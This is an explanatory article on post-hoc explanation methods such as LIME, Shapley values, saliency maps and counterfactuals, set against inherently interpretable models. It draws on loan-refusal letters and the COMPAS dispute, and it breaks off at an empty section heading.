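# Post-hoc explanations of opaque models and the case for inherently interpretable ones

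## What would it take for an explanation to give a model's real reasons?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Such methods exist because people affected by a model's output want to know the reasons for it. Many models now used in lending, medicine and criminal justice are too complicated for a person to follow, or belong to companies that keep them secret. The most prominent critic of these methods, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, holds that institutions making high-stakes decisions should use only models whose reasoning people can read directly. Much of the disagreement is about what makes an explanation of a model correct.

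Suppose a US bank refuses a woman a loan because its model puts her risk of default above the bank's limit. The bank must tell her its "principal reasons", so it sends her a letter listing two, length of residence and debt. Congress has required lenders to give such reasons since it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. According to the legislative history at the start of Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, lawmakers thought applicants would benefit from learning, for example, that a recent change of job had counted against them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) recount in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that lawmakers also thought lenders who must explain themselves are less likely to discriminate. A letter that gave false reasons would defeat both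 purposes.

The official reading of the rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and forbids the lender to leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can cite "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had moved in too recently. The Bureau stated in 2022 that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues report that the statute and the official comment remain in force.

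What would make her list true? Suppose first that the bank uses an old-fashioned scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The Bureau accepts at least two ways of picking the main reasons. The bank may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, or furthest below all applicants. With invented numbers:

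| Factor | Her points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 5 | 15 | 11 |
| Debt | 12 | 18 | 21 |
| Credit history | 20 | 24 | 23 |

When the applicant is compared with applicants near the pass mark, residence is the main reason, with a gap of ten points compared with six for debt. When the comparison is with all applicants, debt is the main reason, with a gap of nine points compared with six for residence. Both orderings are correct for the same scorecard, so the "main reason" depends on which comparison someone chooses as well as on the model.

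### Opaque models and the methods that explain them

Anyone with the scorecard can at least check the list by hand, which isn't possible with an opaque model, or black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it proprietary. Deep neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of calculation, tend to be opaque because they are complicated. COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is opaque because it is secret. Its documentation suggests to Rudin that it would count as interpretable if the company published it. An owner can end secrecy by releasing a formula, but releasing the millions of numbers inside a neural network would not help most readers understand it.

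Post-hoc methods produce several kinds of explanation. A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate the opaque one, either everywhere (a global surrogate) or only near one case, such as our applicant's (a local surrogate). A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in one output, and a lender can turn the largest numbers into a list of reasons. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed writing refusal letters this way, using a calculation from game theory called Shapley values. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the result. In Rudin's example, the applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

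The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, such as the scorecard, whose designers constrain its form so that the people concerned can follow how it reaches each output. Rudin gives no single definition because the form that helps a radiologist may not help a loan officer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) warns that a claim that a model is inherently interpretable must be verified. Researchers had treated attention, a mechanism that weights the words of a text, as a built-in explanation of the language-processing models that contain it, until later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflected what those models did.

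### Matching the output and matching the reasons

Explanations can be judged on fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility, and authors often use the first two terms as synonyms. Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs agree with the model's. If the two give the same answer for 900 applicants out of 1,000, fidelity is 90 percent. Faithfulness is whether an explanation names the inputs and steps that the model actually used. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful.

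Rudin's best-known example shows how an explanation can match a model's predictions (fidelity) without giving its real reasons (faithfulness). Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. In the American data she has worked with, both of those inputs correlate with race. A surrogate that predicts arrest from race could therefore match such a model fairly well, and a judge who read it as an explanation would conclude that the model singles out black defendants for their race.

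A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Take 100 defendants, fifty in group A and fifty in group B, and a model that flags everyone under 25 and takes no other input. Forty-five people in group A are under 25, against five in group B. Now fit a surrogate with the rule "flag group A". It agrees with the model on 45 people in group A and 45 in group B, so its fidelity is 90 percent. Yet if a clerk changes a defendant's group in the file and leaves the age alone, the model's output never moves. The surrogate matches nine outputs in ten and is wrong about the reason every time. (Real correlations are weaker than these, and real surrogates usually combine several inputs.)

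An explanation can fail here in two ways, and Rudin describes a third. For ten of the defendants, the surrogate predicts the wrong output. Rudin objects that if a tenth of explanations are wrong and nobody can tell which, nobody can rely on any of them. For the other ninety, the surrogate predicts the right output from the wrong inputs, and a better fidelity score would not reveal the mistake. The third failure is an explanation that leaves out too much for anyone to understand the model from it. Rudin illustrates this with saliency maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that mattered most to a classifier. For one photograph of a dog, the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Each may accurately show which part of the picture the network used, but neither shows how the network used it. A letter containing only the words "length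 of residence" has partly the same fault.

An explanation's plausibility is a poor guide to any of these failures. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation attached and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no cause to doubt it. They argue that human opinion should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although every highlight misrepresented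 the model's reasoning.

A recent experiment supports the same conclusion. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods meant to stop image models from relying on shortcuts (features that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data). Models with more plausible explanations did not necessarily rely less on the shortcut, and the methods improved the explanations' plausibility more reliably than their accuracy about the model. The setting was deliberately artificial, so the researchers knew where the shortcut was.

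Even when plausibility is set aside, an explanation can be faithful in more than one sense. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose debt is above a limit, and also anyone with less than a year at their address, and our applicant fails on both counts. The bank lists debt as its only reason. This is true if it means that her debt was enough for a refusal, but false if it means that the refusal depended on her debt, since the bank would still refuse her if she paid it off. Shanklin and colleagues show that standard tests of faithfulness differ in the same way. One test keeps only the named inputs and checks whether the output stays the same, while another removes them and checks whether the output changes. The two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness means judging an explanation against the model's behaviour, but that the explanation's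 purpose has to determine what exactly it means. An applicant who wants to know what to fix needs to be told what the refusal depended on, or given both reasons.

Researchers also test stability, or whether an explanation stays the same when they rerun the method or change the case slightly. Jacovi and Goldberg find that such tests commonly assume that similar inputs with similar outputs should have similar explanations. The test is better at catching bad methods than confirming good ones, since a method that answered "debt" for every applicant would be perfectly stable. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation of an opaque model can be wholly faithful, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for which tasks and inputs.

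### The dispute over ProPublica's regression

Rudin offers the recidivism example as a diagnosis of a famous piece of journalism. In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. The score, made by the company Northpointe, draws on 137 questions, and ProPublica noted that race is not among them. Northpointe did not share its calculations, so reporters could not test how changing a defendant's race, or anything else, would affect the score. They had to work from the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida.

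ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression on 6,172 defendants, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of a medium or high score, rather than a low one, while the other factors stay fixed. The factors were race, sex, age, number of prior offences, the seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. Being black had a coefficient of 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by about 1.6. ProPublica reported that black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score, and wrote in its main story that the test had "isolated the effect of race". The published coefficients reproduce the 45 percent figure for one reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 on a felony charge with no priors who did not reoffend. His chance of a higher score is about 18 percent if he is white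 and 26 percent if he is black. With five priors the chances are about 45 and 57 percent, a relative gap of roughly a quarter.

Rudin objects that ProPublica built an explanation model that depended on race and then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, supported the objection with a partial reconstruction of the score. They plotted scores against age and looked at the lower edge of the points, where they expected to find people with no criminal history. Northpointe's documentation gave a formula that was linear in age, but the edge was a curve, steep for the young and flatter later. They subtracted this curve from the scores and trained four kinds of model to predict what remained, once with race as an input and once without. For the general score, the typical error of the best model was 0.506 with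 race and 0.520 without. Including race lowered the error in all eight comparisons, by between 1.5 and 3 percent. They judged the difference too small to show that COMPAS needs race or a proxy for it beyond age and criminal history.

Researchers call the set of all models that predict about equally well on the same data a Rashomon set. If the set contains both models that use race and models that do not, the good fit of a model that uses race does not show that COMPAS uses it. Nor can Rudin and colleagues show that COMPAS ignores race by fitting a model without it. They had no data on the parts of the score that cover education, work and substance abuse, and they say that outsiders cannot verify their hypotheses. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes Northpointe's reply that the published formula was an informal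 description for practitioners. With this reply, Northpointe seems to concede the curve, but the rest of the formula remains secret.

Rudin and colleagues fault ProPublica for using a linear age term, but the published regression sorts age into three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). Their underlying concern still applies, because the regression puts a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old in the same band. Black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants (median age 27 versus 33), so the race coefficient could include some of the effect of age within a band.

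It is also doubtful that ProPublica's regression was a surrogate. One of its variables is whether the defendant later reoffended, which no score could have used because it had not happened yet. Read narrowly, the regression compares the scores of black and white defendants who are alike in the listed respects, which it can do without describing the formula. Rudin would accept calling it a "summary". The phrase about isolating the effect of race suggests that the regression does describe the formula, but the regression cannot support that claim.

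ProPublica's case also rested on error rates, which can be calculated without knowing how COMPAS works. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 percent of black defendants had received a medium or high score, against 23 percent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had received a low score. A medium or high score was still about equally reliable for both groups, since 63 percent of the black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants who received one reoffended. The criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be biased.

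Rudin and colleagues do not dispute the counts, but they argue that error rates that ignore age and criminal history cannot show bias, since ProPublica had thought it necessary to control for both. They tested a rule that predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Like COMPAS, it wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones, by about ten percentage points. The gap for COMPAS is about twice as large, so age alone does not account for all of it. But they also cite a simple model using age and number of priors whose error rates are as unequal as COMPAS's.

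## How do LIME and Shapley-value methods produce an explanation?

ProPublica's reporters had only the scores COMPAS had already given. Someone who can run an opaque model at will can learn more by feeding it altered versions of one person's file and recording how the output changes. LIME and Shapley-value methods are two popular ways to turn these results into a feature attribution.

### LIME step by step

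Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They reasoned that a model too complicated to imitate everywhere may still behave simply near one case. LIME therefore fits a local surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original near that case. The surrogate is usually a linear formula that multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results.

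To explain why the bank refused the woman, LIME first recodes her file into features a person can understand. For a table of numbers, the usual version divides each input's range into four bins with equal numbers of past applicants and records which bin she falls in. The features of a text are its words, and those of a photograph are patches of similar pixels.

The software then generates several thousand artificial applicants. For each input, it picks a bin at random and draws a value from inside it. With text, it deletes random words instead, and with a photograph, it greys out random patches. It runs the bank's model on every artificial applicant, records the outputs, and weights each applicant by how closely it resembles her. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from her file and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls from 1, the value for an exact copy of her.

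Finally, LIME fits the linear formula to these weighted records. Its features are yes-or-no facts, such as whether the artificial applicant's debt lies in the same bin as hers. To keep the explanation short, LIME selects a fixed number K of features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes the less useful coefficients to zero, and then fits coefficients for those K by least squares. The coefficients are the explanation. In symbols, LIME returns

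ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here f is the opaque model, x the case, and G the family of simple formulas. Each z is an artificial case, z′ is its recoded form, and πₓ(z) is its weight. L adds up the weighted squared gaps between the model's outputs and the surrogate's, so it measures how badly the surrogate fits near the case. Ω penalises complexity. In the version Ribeiro and his co-authors tested, Ω is zero for up to K features and infinite beyond that.

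LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one post highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. The researchers could then confirm the fault in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the examples, 99 percent of them in the atheism class.

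"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also describes two limits of the method. First, the features used in an explanation may be unable to express what the model does. For example, a list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Second, if the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, there may be no linear formula that describes it faithfully. The paper suggests measuring how well the surrogate fits the model on the artificial cases and showing users the result.

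### How the neighbourhood changes the answer

A model with one input shows how much LIME's explanation depends on where the artificial cases lie. The model is f(x) = |x|, the absolute value of x, and the case to explain is x = 1. Increasing x from there increases the output by the same amount, so the true local slope is 1. A simplified version of LIME, without binning, draws samples evenly from an interval, weights them equally, and fits a straight line by least squares. The slope of that line is the covariance of x and |x| divided by the variance of x.

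| Samples drawn evenly from | Slope of the fitted line | Line's value at x = 1 (the model's is 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 to 3 | 11/16, about 0.69 | 1.25 |
| −3 to 2 | −37/125, about −0.30 | 0.86 |

On the interval from 0 to 2, the V-shaped model is a straight line, and the surrogate recovers it. The interval from −1 to 3 includes part of the V's falling arm, which flattens the surrogate's slope. The interval from −3 to 2 includes more of the falling arm than the rising one. The covariance is −37/60 and the variance is 25/12, so the slope is about −0.3, which has the wrong sign. A person at x = 1 who relied on that explanation to reduce the output would increase x, and the output would go up.

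The line with the wrong sign is also closer to the model's output at x = 1 than the line fitted from −1 to 3, so comparing the line with the model's output for the applicant would not reveal the error. The check that Ribeiro and his co-authors suggested would do better, because the line fitted from −3 to 2 accounts for only 28 percent of the variation in the outputs over that range, while the line fitted from −1 to 3 accounts for 82 percent over its range.

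An interval centred well to the left of the case may look contrived, but LIME for tables does something similar. It draws its artificial cases from across the training data and relies on the weights to favour those near the applicant. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out the consequences mathematically for models that are linear. If the data for an input have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the kernel width is ν, the weighted sample centres on

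(ν²μ + σ²x) / (ν² + σ²).

When ν equals σ, that point lies halfway between the average applicant and the applicant being explained. As ν grows, it moves towards the average applicant.

For a linear model, each LIME coefficient is on average proportional to the model's true slope for that input, so inputs that the model ignores get coefficients near zero. In a test on a model that used only two of its ten inputs, f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, LIME found the right two but gave them average coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the output depends on both equally strongly.

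The size of a coefficient also depends on the bins. For a linear model, it equals the true slope multiplied by the difference between the input's average value inside the applicant's bin and its average outside, both taken over the weighted sample. If the sample is centred on the middle of her bin, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect for the second input by changing the kernel width from 1 to 0.53. A lender that relied on that explanation would have left out one of the two factors in its model.

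Their analysis simplified some parts of the software, including how it measures distance. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) they analysed the default version and again found that, for linear models, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones and the explanation leaves out inputs the model doesn't use. For models that divide cases into blocks and give each block one output, such as decision trees, they found artefacts that may mislead.

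Choosing a width that keeps the sample close to the case is hard. The default is three quarters of the square root of the number of inputs, which Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, say "cannot be regarded as truly local". If the inputs are in units of standard deviations and the weight follows Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, exp(−D²/2ν²), an artificial applicant who differs from the real one by one standard deviation on every input still gets 41 percent of the maximum weight. But with a very small width, the only artificial applicants who count are in the same bins as the real one, so the surrogate has no differences to learn from. Shrestha and colleagues instead draw samples from a ball around the case and fit a nonlinear surrogate.

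### Shapley values

Shapley-value methods use the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution to a problem in game theory: how a team should divide its winnings when its members contributed unequally and helped one another. In an explanation, the team is the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, called each input's share its SHAP value, for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

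Imagine revealing the inputs one at a time and noting how much each changes the model's expected output. The change depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order. For input i out of M inputs,

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

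Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate this with a decision tree that scores a patient's risk. The score is 80 if the patient has both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. All four combinations of symptoms are equally common, so the average is 20, and a patient with both symptoms has 60 points to explain. Revealing the fever first raises the expected score from 20 to 40, and the cough then raises it to 80. In the reverse order the cough adds 20 and the fever 40. Each symptom therefore gets 30. When the researchers invited 34 people online to divide the 60 points, an even split was the most common answer. (That is evidence that the method is plausible, and has no bearing on whether it is faithful.)

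The main argument for Shapley values is that only they satisfy three axioms, or required properties, which Lundberg and Lee showed using earlier results in game theory. Local accuracy requires the attributions and the average output to add up to the model's output. Missingness requires an input that is absent from the case to get zero. Consistency requires that an input's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are.

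A second tree shows why consistency matters. Its output is the same as the first tree's, plus 10 points whenever the patient has a cough. The Shapley values become 35 for the cough and 30 for the fever. The older Saabas method considers features only in the order the tree splits on them. It gives the cough 40 points in the first tree and 25 in the second, although the cough has a larger effect in the second.

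The uniqueness theorem applies only once v(S) is defined, which requires deciding what it means for an input to be missing. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the software has to fill them in. Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the model's average output over cases that share the known inputs. Since that average is hard to estimate, their software usually fills in the missing inputs from the training data as if they were independent of the known ones.

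### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The formula needs v(S) for every set of inputs, and 30 inputs have more than a billion sets. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with a sample of them. For each sampled set it keeps the known inputs, fills in the rest, runs the model, and then fits a linear formula to the results, as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if there is no complexity penalty and a set containing s of the M inputs has the weight

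(M − 1) / (C(M, s) · s · (M − s)),

where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. With four inputs, a set of one or three has a weight of 1/4 and a set of two has 1/8. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the attributions to add up correctly. LIME's weights favour cases that keep most of the original features, whereas these weights favour nearly empty and nearly full sets equally. Because KernelSHAP samples, its estimates can change from run to run.

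TreeSHAP, developed by Lundberg and colleagues, calculates the values without sampling, but only for decision trees and models that add many trees together. To find v(S), it sends the case down the tree, following the case's own branch at each split on a known input. At a split on a missing input, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the share of training cases that went that way. Repeating this for every set would take time proportional to 2 to the power M. TreeSHAP instead goes down the tree once, tracking the proportion of sets of each size that would reach each leaf, so the time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth. It explained one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

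### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a two-input model to show how filling in absent inputs can affect an explanation. In a loan version of their example, the model outputs 1 (refuse) if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The file also records whether the applicant has paid a late fee, which the model never uses. Everyone who missed a payment paid a fee, and nobody else did. Half of all applicants did both, including the one whose refusal needs explaining. The model's output for her is 1 and the average is 0.5, so the explanation must divide the difference of 0.5 between the two entries.

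| What is known about her | Expected output, rest filled in independently | Expected output, rest filled in conditionally |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Missed payment | 1 | 1 |
| Late fee | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Independent filling draws the missed-payment entry from all applicants, regardless of the fee entry. Learning about the fee then doesn't change the expected output, so the missed payment gets 0.5 and the fee gets 0. Conditional filling draws only from applicants who share the known entry. Anyone with a fee has missed a payment, so learning about the fee raises the expected output to 1. Whichever entry comes first gets the full 0.5, and averaging the two orders gives each entry 0.25, so the fee gets half the credit even though the model never uses it.

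Janzing and colleagues conclude that conditional filling is the wrong definition. The inputs cause the model's output, whatever the causal relations in the outside world, and changing the fee entry would never change the output. They therefore think the correct definition is independent filling, which Lundberg and Lee used as a shortcut to approximate conditional filling. They also note that the SHAP developers later changed their software for trees to match.

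The drawback of independent filling is that it runs the model on combinations that do not occur, such as an applicant with a missed payment and no fee. This does not matter here because the model ignores the fee. But a complicated model trained only on real applicants might give almost any output for such an applicant, and those outputs would affect the explanation.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose, with independent filling being "true to the model" and conditional filling "true to the data". They trained a linear model to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by the two kinds of Shapley value. When they set the top-ranked inputs to their averages, one after another, the predicted risk fell much faster under the independent ranking.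 This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the independent Shapley value of an input is exactly the change in output from setting that input to its average. Still, it shows that a refused applicant would reduce her predicted risk more slowly by following the conditional ranking, which can direct her to inputs that the model barely uses.

For the other purpose, they used gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients. They invented a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, plus random noise, and trained a model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the others. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes, which is useful to a biologist who wants to know which genes matter, not just which ones this model kept.

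Conditional values might also help an auditor because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they can reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive trait that its designers left out. For the same reason, they would be misleading as a description of the model's formula. Like Rudin's surrogate, they could attribute part of a COMPAS score to race even though the score never used it.

Researchers still disagree about the labels "true to the model" and "true to the data". *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that conditional values are true to both, and divides them into a direct effect and an effect through related inputs. It still recommends independent filling for a court and conditional filling for a hospital. Conditional values are also harder to calculate because they require an estimate of how all the inputs vary together,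 as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes.

It seems that a US refusal letter should not give the late fee as a reason. The official comment on the lending rule calls for factors that the lender "actually considered or scored", and the late fee was not one of them.

The bank must also choose a baseline to compare the applicant with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists a row of zeros, the average case and a sample of training cases among the common choices. On a scorecard, with independent filling, an applicant's Shapley value for a factor is her points for that factor minus the reference group's average. If the reference group is applicants at or just above the pass mark, the woman in the earlier example gets −10 for length of residence and −6 for debt. If it is all applicants, she gets −6 and −9. These are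 the same gaps and rankings as in the Bureau's two ways of choosing the main reasons, so using Shapley values does not settle which comparison the bank should make.

### Saliency maps and counterfactual search

The simplest saliency maps colour each pixel by its gradient, which is how fast the score for a class changes when that pixel changes slightly. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated Gradients averages them along a straight path from a baseline image x′ to the actual image x, and multiplies each average by the pixel's total change, xᵢ − x′ᵢ. The resulting attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for x and x′. They depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel gets no credit, however much it matters. For f(x) = |x| at x = 1, Integrated Gradients gives 1 with a baseline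 of 0, but 0 with a baseline of −1, because the output is the same at −1 and 1.

To find a counterfactual, a program starts from the applicant's file x and searches for another file x′ that minimises the distance from x plus a penalty for missing the desired output. It can follow gradients if it can calculate them. Otherwise, it can try many altered files and keep the nearest one that produces the desired output. The designer usually excludes changes that nobody could make, such as becoming younger.

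Which change is "nearest" depends on how distance is measured. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income minus twice their debt is at least $10,000, and an applicant has an income of $40,000 and debts of $16,000. She would qualify with $1,000 less debt or $2,000 more income. Measured in dollars, the change in debt is smaller. But if incomes typically vary by $20,000 and debts by $5,000, the extra income is a tenth of the usual variation and the debt reduction is a fifth, so a search that adjusts for variation would choose the increase in income.

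Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual by entering the altered file. LORE, which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) lists as a variant of LIME, fits a local decision tree as a surrogate and derives both rules and counterfactuals from it. Such a counterfactual may hold for the tree but fail for the bank's model. Even a correct one gives the applicant only one route to approval, and may leave out factors that counted heavily against her.

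### One task under different settings

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight of these attribution methods all fit a linear function g to the opaque model f, choosing the g that minimises a loss averaged over a neighbourhood of the case being explained. The methods differ in which cases make up the neighbourhood and in whether the loss compares the outputs of f and g or their slopes.

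| Method | Neighbourhood of the case | Loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Features switched on or off, with LIME's weights | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched on or off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion (tests features singly) | One feature switched at a time | Outputs |
| C-LIME (LIME without the recoding) | Random noise added | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added | Slopes |
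| Plain gradient | Random noise, shrinking to nothing | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Case multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Case multiplied by a number just below 1 | Slopes |

In this scheme a switched-off feature is zero, so how to fill in missing inputs becomes part of the choice of neighbourhood. Han and colleagues exclude several methods from the scheme, including Grad-CAM, a common way of drawing saliency maps. Counterfactual search does not fit either, because it need not build a surrogate.

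They also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If a model is not linear, then for any linear explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the closest linear function. For example, if the model is |x|, a line fitted between 0 and 2 matches it exactly there, but at x = −1 the line gives −1 and the model gives 1. The theorem does not imply that the bad neighbourhood is near the case being explained, so the explanation may still be useful to an applicant who will only make small changes.

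Han and colleagues propose that when a model is linear, an explanation method should be able to recover it. LIME fails to do so for a model with true coefficients of 10 and −10, giving 11.4 and −4.1 instead. Han and colleagues trace the problem to LIME's recoding of the inputs as yes-or-no features, because a formula over such features cannot reproduce a function of continuous inputs.

For models that are not linear, they conclude that nobody can name the best explanation without first specifying the neighbourhood. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that even then a single explanation reveals nothing about a model unless we also know something else, such as that the model is simple. The refused applicant usually doesn't know which neighbourhood or baseline the bank chose, because a letter listing "length of residence" and "debt" indicates neither.

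## How closely do these explanations match the model, and how stable are they?

A researcher who can run the bank's model can check whether the reasons in the applicant's letter match it. Researchers have run such tests on LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps, mostly with public datasets. The results depend a good deal on how the researchers score the explanations.

### Scoring fidelity

One common score for a surrogate is the local R-squared. The researcher generates artificial cases around the applicant, runs the model f and the surrogate g on each of them, and calculates

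R² = 1 − Σ (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ (f(z) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the model's average output over those cases. A perfect match scores 1. A surrogate that does no better than answering f̄ every time scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

Other researchers report the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between f and g. If the outputs are probabilities, an error of 0.1 means a typical miss of ten percentage points. A surrogate can do well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose the model's outputs near the applicant are spread evenly between 0.70 and 0.72. A surrogate that answers 0.71 for everyone has an error of only about 0.006, but its R² is 0 because it explains none of the variation. Neither score means much unless the researcher also reports how large the neighbourhood was and how much the model's output varied inside it.

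Some feature attributions come without a surrogate whose outputs can be compared with the model's, so researchers test them by replacing the top-ranked inputs with average values and measuring how far the model's output moves. If it hardly moves, the ranking looks wrong. But an input can matter even if replacing it alone changes nothing, as with the applicant who failed on both debt and residence. Average values can also produce unrealistic applicants, as independent filling does.

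### Right on average and wrong for the applicant

R² and the mean error both average over the neighbourhood, so a score can be good even when the error is large in one place. Suppose a bank's model outputs 1 (refuse) only for people who have moved recently, have high debts and have missed a payment, and 0 for everyone else. These three facts make eight combinations. The linear formula that best fits all eight, counted equally, starts at −0.25 and adds 0.25 for each fact that holds. It comes within 0.25 of the model for seven combinations. Its largest error is for the applicant with all three facts, where it gives 0.5 and the model gives 1. This is the only applicant the bank refuses, and the one most likely to ask why.

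Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) looked for this problem in neural networks trained on 16 public datasets, including credit approvals and COMPAS records. They converted the inputs into yes-or-no facts and chose ten cases from each dataset. For each case, LIME fitted a surrogate with five coefficients to 5,000 artificial cases, which differed from the real one in about a quarter of these facts. In all 160 cases, the surrogate and the network gave different outputs for the case being explained.

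Some gap is normal, since a fitted line rarely passes through any given point, but many of these gaps were large. With values on a scale from −1 to 1, the average gap ranged from 0.026 on a dataset of medical charges to 0.783 on one called Nomao. In 7 of the 80 classification cases, the gap exceeded 1. Because the labels are −1 and 1, a surrogate that falls short by more than 1 is closer to the opposite label.

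Koriche and his co-authors then built surrogates that must agree with the model at the case being explained, a condition they call anchoring, and compared them with LIME on two measures. Fidelity error is the average squared gap between surrogate and model over the whole neighbourhood of the case. Relevance error is how much the model's output varies among cases that share the features named in the explanation. In their loan example, the explanation for an approval is an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of at most 30 percent of income. A relevance error of 0.02 means that 2 percent of the applicants who meet both conditions would get a different decision.

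LIME had a lower fidelity error than the exact version of the anchored method on 14 of the 16 datasets, but its relevance error was higher on 15 and equal on the other. The relevance errors for LIME and the anchored method were 0.043 and 0.007 on the credit approvals, and 0.137 and 0.070 on the COMPAS records. Koriche and colleagues conclude that an explanation can be faithful on average and still "wrong precisely where the user reads it".

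The researchers designed both the relevance score and the methods that do well on it, and results varied widely between cases. For both methods, the standard deviation across the ten COMPAS cases was larger than the average error. The direction of the results was still almost the same on every dataset, and the gap between the explanation's output and the model's at the explained case does not depend on the choice of score. But matching the model's output at that case does not make an explanation faithful.

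### How well LIME and its successors fit

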